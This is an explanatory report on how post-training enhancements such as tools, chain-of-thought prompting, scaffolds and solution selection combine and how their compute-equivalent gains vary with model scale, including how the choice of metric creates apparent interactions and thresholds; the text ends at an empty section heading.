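# Do post-training enhancements compound, and how do their gains change with model scale?

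## Post-training enhancements and the two questions about them

Training a large language model begins with pretraining, a long and expensive process in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Researchers measure pretraining by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute increases with the amount of text and the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Common estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and roughly 50 million dollars of computing.

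A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a model after pretraining, using a small fraction of the compute that pretraining took. It may be an extra sentence in the prompt, a connection to a web browser, or a round of fine-tuning (further training on a much smaller and more specific set of examples). The base model is the model before it receives the enhancement under study. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed these techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and estimated that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute of pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Many enhancements didn't change the compute needed to run the model, though a few multiplied it by about 100.

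These percentages cover only the final run, not the search for a recipe that works. Manning's *Appendix C. Practical Issues*, a guide to running post-training experiments, puts that search at 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. Developers have also begun to use much more compute in the final run, chiefly to make reasoning models, which produce long intermediate reasoning without being asked. The early ones probably took less than 20% more compute than their predecessors, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI focused on scaling post-training, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* gives this as one reason the model needed less total training compute than its predecessor. Prompts and tools still require little compute, but training a model to reason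 does so only if the developer chooses to keep that training small.

### Five kinds of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues sort enhancements into tools, prompting, scaffolds, solution choice and data, and they note that the categories overlap.

Toolformer, an example of the first, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a few other programs while it writes. The best-known prompting enhancement is step-by-step prompting, also called chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. A scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is the program around a model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and decides when to stop. One scaffold, Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), has the model propose several next moves, tries them out, asks the model to reflect on what failed, and searches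 the resulting tree for the best path.

Solution choice means generating many answers and picking one. In an early version for school mathematics, a model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second copy, fine-tuned to judge correctness, chose one. Majority voting uses no judge and submits the most common answer. As for data, one team had models write programming puzzles with solutions, ran the solutions through an interpreter, and fine-tuned the models on those that worked.

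### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a multiple-choice knowledge test need not be the same amount of progress, so the survey needed a common unit. Davidson and colleagues chose training compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an enhancement's improvement, and they define it in four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute $C$ and measure its performance $p$ without the enhancement. The training should be optimal, so that no smaller amount of compute would reach $p$.
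2. Measure the performance $p^*$ of a model trained optimally with the same compute $C$, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach $p^*$, again with optimal training.
4. The gain is $C'/C$.

They ran no experiments of their own and worked from published results, which often allow only a lower bound. If a small model with the enhancement beats a large model without it, the gain is at least the ratio of their training compute. Elsewhere they fitted a line. One improved way of training a judge of solutions added 8 points on a mathematics benchmark where 200 times more pretraining compute had added 20, so the gain came to $200^{8/20}$, or about 8. The figures for the five examples above look like this:

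| Kind | Enhancement | Base model | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of pretraining | Cost of running, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | 6.7 billion parameters | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Step-by-step prompting | PaLM, 62 billion | about 9 on school mathematics | 0 | 10 |
| Scaffold | LATS | GPT-3.5, size undisclosed | over 10 on programming | 0 | 80 |
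| Solution choice | Judge of 100 solutions | GPT-3, 6 billion | over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Self-written puzzles | GPT-Neo, 125 million | over 22 on programming | 0.04% | 1 |

Individual entries are not very reliable, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. The 9 for step-by-step prompting comes from Google's PaLM models. The largest of these had too little training for its size, which makes the enhancement look better than it is. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate on a family of Anthropic models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth they got 0.05, because the larger model scored below the smaller one without step-by-step prompting, even though the prompting raised the larger model's score by more than ten points.

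The measure fails wherever extra pretraining does not raise the score. It is also meaningless for tasks that a bare model cannot attempt, such as placing an order on a website, and those are the tasks people build scaffolds for.

### How gains combine, and how they change with scale

Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at a single scale, the one used in the original paper, with scales ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3.5. They left open how an enhancement's gain changes with training compute and how much improvement several enhancements yield together. The rest of this report covers the evidence on these two questions.

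The first question is how enhancements combine. Suppose one enhancement has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 and another has a gain of 4. If the gains multiply, the pair has a gain of 20. If they overlap because both enhancements correct some of the same mistakes, the combined gain is between 5 and 20. If they interfere, the pair does worse than the better of the two alone. Gains can also add, so that enhancements that raise a score by 10 and 6 points separately raise it by 16 together. The interaction between two enhancements is the difference between their combined effect and the sum of their separate effects. It is always relative to a stated measure, because factors that multiply in compute add on a logarithmic scale, and a percentage score has a floor and a ceiling that compute lacks.

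Davidson and colleagues suspected that the gains from different enhancements overlap. The largest gains in their survey came from combinations, with cleaned data and majority vote together gaining over 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks, but they doubted those estimates. Multiplying the individual gains in full would also soon give absurdly large numbers. They couldn't say more because too few studies reported enhancements both singly and together.

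One early estimate suggested instead that gains multiply when enhancements are combined. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, estimated gains on a benchmark of questions that need several steps of research. They put the gain at about 4 for ReAct, a simple scaffold that alternates reasoning with actions, about 400 for LATS, and about 1,850 for both together. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 1,600. But Davidson and colleagues, working from the same results, took the 400 to be the gain of LATS *over* ReAct. If they are right, the apparent multiplication comes from misreading that figure.

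The second question is whether gains grow, shrink, or stay constant as the base model scales up, or appear only above some threshold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a paper on pretraining methods, makes this precise by replacing the single number for the gain with a function $f(C)$. The improved method needs only $C/f(C)$ compute to match what the old method does with compute $C$. The function is flat if the gain is constant, and it equals 1 before rising if the gain appears only above a threshold.

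This function measures how much less training compute an enhanced model needs to match a plain one, while the four steps above measure how much more a plain model needs to match an enhanced one. The two agree only if the gain is constant. Suppose an enhancement makes a model trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP as good as a plain one trained with $10^{24}$, and a model trained with $4 \times 10^{22}$ as good as a plain one trained with $10^{23}$. Then the gain at $10^{23}$ FLOP is 10 by the four steps and 2.5 by this function.

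In 2023, the limited evidence mostly suggested that gains grow with model scale. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all, and step-by-step prompting usually helped bigger models more. But Lifland and colleagues cite OpenAI as saying that GPT-4 gained less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 had.

### Forecasts and safety margins

For forecasters the question of combination is worth several orders of magnitude. Lifland and colleagues wanted to know how much better an existing model becomes as people invent new enhancements for it. They estimated a total gain for each of the five kinds, sorted the totals from largest to smallest, and combined them as

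$$G_0 \times G_1^{M} \times G_2^{M^2} \times G_3^{M^3} \times G_4^{M^4}$$

where $M$ is a guess at how well the kinds combine. At $M = 1$ they multiply in full, and at $M = 0$ only the largest counts. Their totals were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. Put through the formula, these give a combined gain of about 1,200 at $M = 0.3$, about 45,000 at their preferred 0.6, and about 2.4 million at 0.8. The trend over time moves accordingly, from a factor of 4 a year at the low end to a factor of 40 at the high end. They chose 0.6 largely by intuition, said so, and concluded that experiments on combinations were the obvious next step. They also advised dropping the compute-equivalent gain in favour of raw performance for long-range forecasts.

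Safety evaluators face the same uncertainty. When they test a model for dangerous capabilities, say in hacking or weapons design, they learn what it can do with today's enhancements, but others may add better ones after the model is released or stolen. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend a safety buffer, meaning that protective measures should start below the level of capability that would be dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that regulators express the buffer as equivalent pretraining compute, and considers it unlikely that enhancements will let a model skip several generations of scaling. That judgement depends on the gains overlapping, because if they multiplied freely, the five totals above would come to more than 800 million.

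METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to estimate how large the buffer should be using 195 tasks in programming, research and question answering (METR, 2024). With one basic scaffold, the pretrained version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%, a rise about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR then added better tools and had a trained reward model choose among eight candidate actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did worse than METR's basic one.

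This suggests that the gains overlap. If they generally do, a model that has already had competent post-training needs only a modest buffer. METR warned that its results were not conclusive and expected that substantial further gains were possible. If gains grow with scale, a buffer that was large enough for GPT-4 would also be too small for its successors.

Rules have since moved towards drawing out models' abilities more thoroughly before release. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should evaluate models with methods that are at least state of the art and that match what likely misusers could do (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025). These methods include scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompting. More thorough testing leaves less for the buffer to cover, but it cannot include enhancements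 that nobody has invented yet.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The most direct way to study scale is a size comparison, which applies one enhancement to models of several sizes, ideally from one family. Since little else varies, a change in the gain is probably due to size, but these experiments are expensive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) covers ten model sizes and eleven pretraining budgets. Its models learn from records of human games and then solve puzzles by giving a sequence of moves. Fine-tuning on the moves alone raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt at every size. When a puzzle counted as solved if any of sixteen attempts succeeded, the same fine-tuning helped less as the models grew.

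That result is finer-grained than any comparison of commercial products could give, but its largest compute budget was $6.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, around 300,000 times less than the estimate for GPT-4. *Scale or Reason?* (2025), which compares training on reasoning with training on plain answers, tests models of up to 14 billion parameters. Any claim that a trend continues beyond the largest size tested is an assumption.

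Measuring interactions requires a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of components being on or off. Three components need 8 versions of the system and six need 64, each run on every task, so researchers tend to use fewer tasks. Many papers instead report a ladder, which needs fewer runs because components are added one at a time and stay in. The 2022 paper on AlphaCode, a programming system, reports a ladder of six enhancements to a one-billion-parameter model. The share of problems solved went from 6.7% to 6.6, 7.7, 6.8, 10.6, 12.4 and finally 12.2%. The last step, which grouped similar programs before choosing among them, seems to have been useless. That may be only because the five earlier enhancements already provided the same benefit, but a ladder can't show whether this is so, since it never tests the last step without them.

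Comparisons of commercial models can include frontier models, but how the models differ is not fully known. Epoch AI estimated the gain from reasoning training by comparing OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, and found a factor of about 9 on a test of graduate-level science. For Anthropic's models, it had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Estimates across model pairs ranged from 1 to 100. The reasoning models also wrote far more text per answer, and the estimates include the effects of other training improvements.

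Another approach is to study the whole field instead of pairs. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 evaluation results to estimate how high the best models score for a given amount of pretraining compute. This curve shows what current post-training practice can achieve with a given compute budget, but not which enhancements are responsible.

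Successive releases are evidence of absorption, in which a model starts doing by itself what once required an outside technique. In 2022 users had to ask for step-by-step reasoning, whereas o1 produced it unprompted. The change is clear, but its cause is harder to establish because a new release usually differs from the old one in data, training and sometimes size, and developers seldom publish the details.

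Mathematical proofs avoid all these confounds but hold only under their assumptions. Suppose a model answers a two-choice question by majority vote, and each sampled answer is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A vote of three is then right with probability 0.648, and this probability approaches 1 as the number of votes grows. If each answer is right with probability 0.4 instead, a vote of three is right with probability 0.352, and the probability approaches 0 with more votes. Using this theorem to predict the gain on a benchmark therefore requires knowing on how many questions the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

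## How the choice of measure makes gains appear to add, multiply or shrink

Suppose a base model answers half the questions on a test correctly. One enhancement alone lifts it to 70%, and so does another. What should the model score with both, if neither helps or hinders the other? There are at least four defensible answers:

- If percentage points add, 50 + 20 + 20 gives 90%.
- If accuracy ratios multiply, each enhancement multiplies the score by 1.4, which gives 98%.
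- If error ratios multiply, each enhancement leaves 60% of the mistakes in place, so 18% of the answers are still wrong and the score is 82%.
- If log-odds add, the result is 84.5%.

The log-odds of a score are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Raising a score from 50% to 70% raises its log-odds from 0 to 0.85. A second gain of the same size in log-odds brings them to 1.69, which is a score of 84.5%.

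Suppose a researcher tests both enhancements together and measures 84%. That is 6 points below what the first rule predicts and 14 below what the second predicts, so by either rule the enhancements overlap. By the third rule they slightly reinforce each other, and by the fourth they are independent to within half a point. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error of that score would be about 1.6 points, so this measurement couldn't distinguish the last two rules.

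If two enhancements each raise a score from 50% to 70% on their own, their combined effect depends on which mistakes they correct. Their point gains add, giving 90%, when they correct entirely different questions. Their error ratios multiply, giving 82%, when each corrects a random 40% of the mistakes that would otherwise remain. Adding points or multiplying scores can't work for a third enhancement of the same strength, since the score would reach 110% or 137%, respectively.

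### From log-odds to training compute

Suppose that the log-odds rise by one unit for every tenfold increase in training compute. A step of 0.85 is then worth a factor of $10^{0.85}$, or about 7. Both enhancements together, if their log-odds add, are worth about 49, which is 7 times 7. In general, if an enhancement shifts the log-odds by $\Delta$ and tenfold compute shifts them by $b$, the compute-equivalent gain is

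$$G = 10^{\Delta/b}$$

and adding two shifts multiplies the two gains.

When converted to compute, the observed 84% corresponds to a combined gain of about 46, just short of the product of the two separate gains. If the two enhancements corrected mistakes independently, the score would be 82%, which corresponds to a gain of only 33. They would therefore count as overlapping when measured in compute.

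The formula also explains why these gains grow where the scaling curve flattens. If tenfold compute raises the log-odds by half a unit instead of one, matching the same step from 50% to 70% takes about 50 times more pretraining compute. At a quarter of a unit, it takes about 2,500 times more. The factor grows because pretraining has become less efficient, while the improvement from the enhancement is unchanged. The estimates of Davidson and colleagues also depend on how much pretraining improves scores. Their factor of 8 for a better-trained judge of solutions would have been about 69 if 200 times more pretraining had added 10 points instead of 20.

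A percentage score changes more slowly near 0% and 100%, even when its log-odds rise steadily. Under the original assumption, going from 50% to 55% takes 1.6 times the compute, and going from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times. An enhancement that adds five points to a model at 50% and to another at 90% would therefore look equivalent to a compute multiplier more than three times as large on the stronger model.

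### One constant effect at three model sizes

The same arithmetic can turn a constant effect into a trend with model size. Take three models that score 10%, 50% and 90%, each with about 160 times the training compute of the one before, and give each the same shift of 0.85 in log-odds:

| Score before and after | Points gained | Accuracy ratio | Share of mistakes removed | Compute-equivalent gain |
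|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 21% | 11 | 2.1 | 12% | 7 |
| 50% to 70% | 20 | 1.4 | 40% | 7 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 1.06 | 55% | 7 |

As model size increases, the effect grows and then shrinks when measured in points, shrinks steadily as an accuracy ratio, and grows steadily as a share of mistakes removed. A paper that measured gains in points and tested only the two smaller models could correctly report that larger models benefit more, while one that tested only the two larger models could correctly report the opposite.

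Log-odds are an imperfect scale. They make no allowance for guessing, which alone scores 25% on a test with four options per question. Averaging across questions also distorts the results. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering each question correctly on half of a test and a 90% chance on the other half. Its average is 50%. Raising the log-odds by 0.85 on every question lifts the average to 58%, and a second such increase lifts it to 68%. Someone who saw only the averages and added their log-odds gains would have predicted 66%, and would wrongly conclude that the two enhancements reinforce each other, when their log-odds gains simply add on each question.

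### Interactions that vanish when the scale changes

In *On interpretation of interactions*, the psychologist Loftus (1978) showed that the same recall scores can support different conclusions about forgetting, because the chance of a correct answer is only an indirect sign of the quality of the stored information. Loftus imagined a memory experiment that measures recall after 5 and after 20 seconds under two conditions, with recall dropping further in one condition than in the other. Loftus then drew four rising curves that might connect the quality of the information to the chance of a correct answer. With two of the curves, people forgot faster in the condition where recall dropped further. With the third they forgot equally fast in both conditions, and with the fourth they forgot faster in the other condition.

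In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometres per hour saves 30 minutes, but the same increase of 10 kilometres per hour saves only about 14 minutes when the driver starts at 60. They call an interaction removable if it disappears under some monotonic transformation, which is one that preserves the order of the scores. An interaction is nonremovable only if the lines on the graph cross, meaning that one factor reverses the direction of the other's effect.

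In the worked example, any combined score above 70% is therefore compatible with additivity on some scale. Below 70%, adding the second enhancement harms a model that already has the first, and no order-preserving scale can turn that harm into a benefit. This makes interference between enhancements a much safer finding than overlap. Similarly, if a technique lowers the scores of small models and raises those of large ones, as some studies report for step-by-step prompting, the interaction between technique and model size remains under any order-preserving rescaling. If the technique helps both but helps large models more, a rescaling may remove the interaction.

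An enhancement that has no effect on small models is a borderline case. Wagenmakers and colleagues advise caution because a test that is too hard can hide a small effect, and failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove that there is none. They consider floor and ceiling effects one case of a deeper problem, since misleading interactions can also arise in the middle of a scale. They classified four of the 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of a journal on ageing as nonremovable.

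Knowing that the curve is S-shaped, as it is for log-odds, doesn't help unless one knows its exact form. Loftus points out that such a curve bends one way at the bottom and the other way at the top. More data can help, though. With three model sizes and three strengths of an enhancement, say three numbers of samples, a researcher can check a condition called double cancellation. Suppose that

1. the large model at medium strength beats the medium model at high strength, and
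2. the medium model at low strength beats the small model at medium strength.

If the effects of size and strength add on any scale, the large model at low strength must then beat the small model at high strength, because adding the two inequalities cancels the shared terms. In one of Loftus's examples, the first two comparisons hold (0.70 against 0.65 and 0.45 against 0.35) but the third fails (0.50 against 0.55), so no order-preserving rescaling of the scores can remove the interaction.

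A removable interaction can still matter in practice. A company that wants more tasks done cares about points, and in the worked example its second enhancement adds 14 points instead of 20, whatever the proper scale for ability may be. Loftus's warning applies to inferences from the score to something underlying it, such as the claim that larger models are better at using a technique.

### Thresholds that come from the metric

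In 2022 a group of researchers collected tasks on which small language models scored near chance and large ones did well. They called these abilities emergent because they appeared only in larger models and could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the choice of metric produced many of these sudden jumps in performance.

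Their argument starts from tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and $p$ rises smoothly with size. If the task needs $L$ correct tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is $p^L$. For an answer of five tokens, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.75 lifts accuracy from 3% to 24%, and raising it to 0.95 lifts accuracy to 77%. An enhancement that raised $p$ slightly would seem to do nothing for a weak model and a great deal for a stronger one. Small test sets strengthen this impression, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

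Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy rose sharply with size on the longer answers. When they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would need changing, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model rates the right option highest.

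They didn't claim that real jumps are impossible, and several replies report some. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters and compared their scores on twelve datasets with their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On four of the datasets, two of exam questions and two of mathematics problems, the models stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained on the two exam datasets when Du and colleagues used a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the right option. The Brier score, another continuous measure, did improve before the threshold, but they argue that this need not reflect progress on the task.

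A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), objects to the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, too low to count as emergence, despite the leap from 20% to 90%. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training in several continuous measures at once. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. Testing whether an enhancement works only above a certain model size therefore requires a continuous measure and enough questions to detect small effects below that size.

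### Five scaffolds on four small models

Wang and Huang (2026) ran into several of these problems in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, which tests whether a scaffold matters more or less as the model grows. They gave 18 tasks to every combination of five scaffolds and four models, for a total of 360 runs. Three of the models are from the Qwen3.5 family, with 0.75, 1.9 and 4.7 billion parameters, and the fourth is IBM's Granite 4.2, with 3.7 billion. Each task required the model to produce files, such as a report or a cleaned dataset, and an automatic checker scored only those files, from 0 to 1. A run that used up its time limit scored zero.

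Wang and Huang built one of the scaffolds, Mingbird, for small models. OpenCode and goose are full products designed around strong models, pi is a minimal kit with four tools, and mini-swe-agent only lets the model write shell commands. Mingbird had the highest average with all four models, and its lead was statistically clear in 13 of the 16 comparisons with a rival at a given model size.

Whether scaffolds matter more or less with size turned out to depend on the estimator. Wang and Huang tried four. The slopes give the change per tenfold increase in parameters, with 95% intervals in brackets:

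| Estimator | 0.75B | 1.9B | 3.7B (Granite) | 4.7B | Slope, all four models | Slope, Qwen only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst scaffold | 0.653 | 0.601 | 0.791 | 0.782 | +0.198 [−0.078, +0.476] | +0.206 [−0.132, +0.507] |
| The same without mini-swe-agent | 0.533 | 0.286 | 0.791 | 0.318 | +0.011 [−0.302, +0.257] | −0.255 [−0.579, +0.031] |
| Mingbird minus goose | 0.523 | 0.246 | 0.482 | 0.262 | −0.195 [−0.494, +0.100] | −0.332 [−0.639, −0.025] |
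| Mingbird minus best rival | 0.461 | 0.246 | −0.061 | 0.071 | −0.591 [−0.836, −0.251] | −0.459 [−0.701, −0.151] |

The rise in the top row is a floor effect. The mini-swe-agent scaffold requires a command in a fixed format in every reply, and the three Qwen models repeatedly failed to supply one, so the scaffold averaged 0.012, 0.029 and 0.150 with them. When the worst scaffold scores near zero, the difference between the best and worst scaffolds is little more than the best scaffold's score, which rises as models improve. Without mini-swe-agent, the slope across all four models almost disappears.

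A ceiling on scores can instead make a gain appear to shrink as models grow. At 4.7 billion parameters, Mingbird and goose both got full marks on six of the fifteen tasks, and these ties pulled the average gap down to 0.262. On the other nine tasks the gap averaged 0.436, much closer to the 0.523 at the smallest size.

The peak at 3.7 billion parameters comes from the switch from the Qwen model family to Granite. OpenCode scored 0.295 with the 1.9-billion-parameter Qwen model, zero with Granite, and 0.632 with the largest Qwen model. Granite's zero raises the second row to 0.791 for that model, compared with 0.286 and 0.318 at the neighbouring sizes. Granite is larger than the model before it, but it wasn't more capable with every scaffold.

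Only the bottom row declines clearly across all four models. Wang and Huang attribute this to improvement in the rivals, chiefly pi, whose average rose from 0.172 to 0.893 while Mingbird's rose from 0.664 to 0.968. Someone choosing between Mingbird and the best alternative therefore has less to gain on the largest model. This doesn't show that scaffolds in general matter less there, since the remaining scaffolds still lagged well behind. The gap to goose also declines clearly among the Qwen models, but the whole decline happens between the first and second sizes.

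Converting scores to log-odds can reverse how gains compare across model sizes, even when the runs are the same. On the three Qwen models, from smallest to largest, Mingbird's lead over goose is 0.48, 0.22 and 0.25 in raw averages, and about 2.2, 0.9 and 2.5 in log-odds. The lead on the largest model is therefore about half the lead on the smallest in raw averages, but slightly bigger in log-odds. The conversion is rough because the scores are averages of partial credit.

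Wang and Huang also switched off one part of Mingbird, a set of six checks that a run must pass before it can end. The checks added 0.080, 0.117 and −0.004 to the score on the three Qwen models, and the slope of −0.104 has an interval from −0.414 to +0.220. The ceiling affects this result too, because Mingbird with the checks scored 0.980 on the largest model. Removing another part, a rule that blocks repeated identical actions, had a much larger effect. It lowered the score by 0.411 on the smallest model, the only one on which they tested it.

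Mingbird's average varied by as much as 0.233 when the same configuration was repeated. The two smallest models also ran at higher numerical precision than the others, so comparing them with larger models also meant comparing different precisions. To test the effect of precision, Wang and Huang ran Granite at four precision levels with both Mingbird and pi. Mingbird's lead grew with precision when late runs scored zero, but showed no trend when those runs received credit for the files they had left behind.

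They conclude that a valid claim about scaffolds and model size needs three things that their own experiment lacked:

1. None of the scaffolds in the comparison may be stuck at the floor.
2. The tasks must leave room for improvement at the largest size. When Wang and Huang tried a model with 35.5 billion parameters, Mingbird and goose both averaged about 0.95, so a larger model on the same tasks would have settled nothing.
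3. Every size must include models from at least two families, or else the slope must come from a single family.

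## Step-by-step prompting and tool use across model sizes

Davidson and colleagues claimed that enhancements often need a sufficiently large model, citing one paper on step-by-step prompting and one on Toolformer. Each paper tested a single technique on models of several sizes and found that at some sizes it had no effect or even made results worse. But step-by-step prompting seemed to need tens of billions of parameters to help, while tool use needed fewer than one billion.

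### Step-by-step prompting in 2022

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, placed eight solved problems in the prompt before each test question. In the plain version these examples gave only the answers, while in the step-by-step version they also spelled out the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps, the models solved the following percentages:

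| Family | Parameters | Plain | Step by step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 (sizes presumed) | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
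| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

Every model with 8 billion parameters or fewer did worse when it reasoned first. Because reasoning first hurts small models and helps larger ones, the interaction is not an artefact of how accuracy is measured. The losses look small because the scores are already near zero, but they appear in all three families that include small models, and they are larger on easier problems. On MAWPS, an easier problem set, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model's score fell from 8.8% to 3.5%.

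Some of this harm came from models that never gave an answer. On AQuA, a test of algebra problems with five options each, the smallest LaMDA model fell from 23.5% to 8.3% when it reasoned first. Guessing would score 20%, so many of the model's replies probably named no option. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often repeated themselves or never reached a conclusion.

The size at which step-by-step prompting starts to help varied by model family and task in Wei and colleagues' results, though they put the minimum at about 100 billion parameters. Step-by-step prompting tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion parameters but raised LaMDA's by only 2.5 points at 68 billion. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM model lost a little on GSM8K but rose from 55.1% to 75.2% at judging whether sentences about sports were plausible. The largest GPT-3 model fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on a test of commonsense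 questions. Wei and colleagues caution that model size is correlated with other factors, such as training compute.

### Why unreliable steps cancel the gain

Step-by-step reasoning requires several skills, including understanding the question, planning the steps, doing the arithmetic and arriving at an answer. If any of them fails, the answer is usually wrong. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, errors are independent and the model never recovers from one. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves the problem about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time solves it about 90% of the time.

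Suppose the model could also guess the answer directly and be right 5% of the time. With 70% reliability per step, step-by-step reasoning succeeds only 3% of the time, so the prompt lowers the score. At 80% per step, it succeeds 11% of the time, and the prompt more than doubles the score. A modest improvement in each skill therefore makes a harmful prompt useful. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain sudden jumps as products of the metric. The metric can't be the whole explanation here, because under the same metric direct guessing scores higher at 70% reliability and step-by-step reasoning scores higher at 80%.

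Wei and colleagues provide some evidence for this mechanism. They used a program as a calculator to recompute the equations in each chain of reasoning and carry the corrected results forward. On ASDiv, another set of word problems, reasoning alone raised the 20-billion-parameter UL2's accuracy from 16.0% to 16.9%, and adding the calculator raised it to 34.3%. The calculator was useful only in combination with written reasoning, because a bare answer contains no equations to correct. It did not help the largest PaLM model, which scored 73.9% without it and 72.6% with it, even though that model still had room to improve. On the harder GSM8K problems, the calculator raised UL2's accuracy only from 4.4% to 6.9%, presumably because the model was also making other kinds of mistakes.

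In another test, models had to join the last letters of the words in a name, after seeing examples that showed the procedure for two-word names. PaLM with 62 billion parameters got about 85% of two-word names right, 60% of three-word names and 13% of four-word names. With 540 billion parameters, it got about 99%, 95% and 63%. The smaller model's score drops faster than it would if errors were independent, probably because handling names longer than those in the examples adds difficulty.

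The content of the steps matters as well as their number. When Wei and colleagues had the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model write a row of dots instead of reasoning, it solved 6.4% of GSM8K problems, about the same as with the plain prompt. Extra computation alone did not help, so a small model whose steps are mostly wrong gains little from writing them.

### Toolformer at five sizes

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained models to use tools with only a handful of human demonstrations. A language model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary text, and a program ran them. The researchers kept only the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict, then fine-tuned the model on the text with those calls included.

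Schick and colleagues tested tool use on four GPT-2 models, with 124 million, 355 million, 775 million and 1.6 billion parameters, and on GPT-J, with 6.7 billion. The tools were a calculator, a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search engine. The two smallest models generally did about equally well with and without tools, and a benefit appeared at around 775 million parameters. The exception was Wikipedia search, which also helped smaller models. Schick and colleagues attribute this to the search engine being comparatively easy to use.

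Larger models also did better without tools, but the gap between scores with and without tools didn't close. The 6.7-billion-parameter version with all five tools scored 14.8% on ASDiv with the tools switched off and 40.4% with them on. On T-REx, where the model completes statements with a missing fact, the score rose from 34.9% to 53.5%. On TriviaQA, where the model relied mostly on Wikipedia search, the gain was only 2 points.

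Even at this size, the benefit depended on how the model was run. Normally, a model starts a tool call only if the marker that opens one is its most likely next token. Under that rule, the 6.7-billion-parameter model called a tool on 8.5% of the questions in the WebQuestions dataset and gained 0.4 points. When Schick and colleagues let it start a call whenever the marker was among the ten most likely tokens, it called a tool on every question and gained 7.4 points. Someone who tested only the first rule could have concluded that a model with 6.7 billion parameters was too small to benefit from a search engine.

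### Smooth curves from many models

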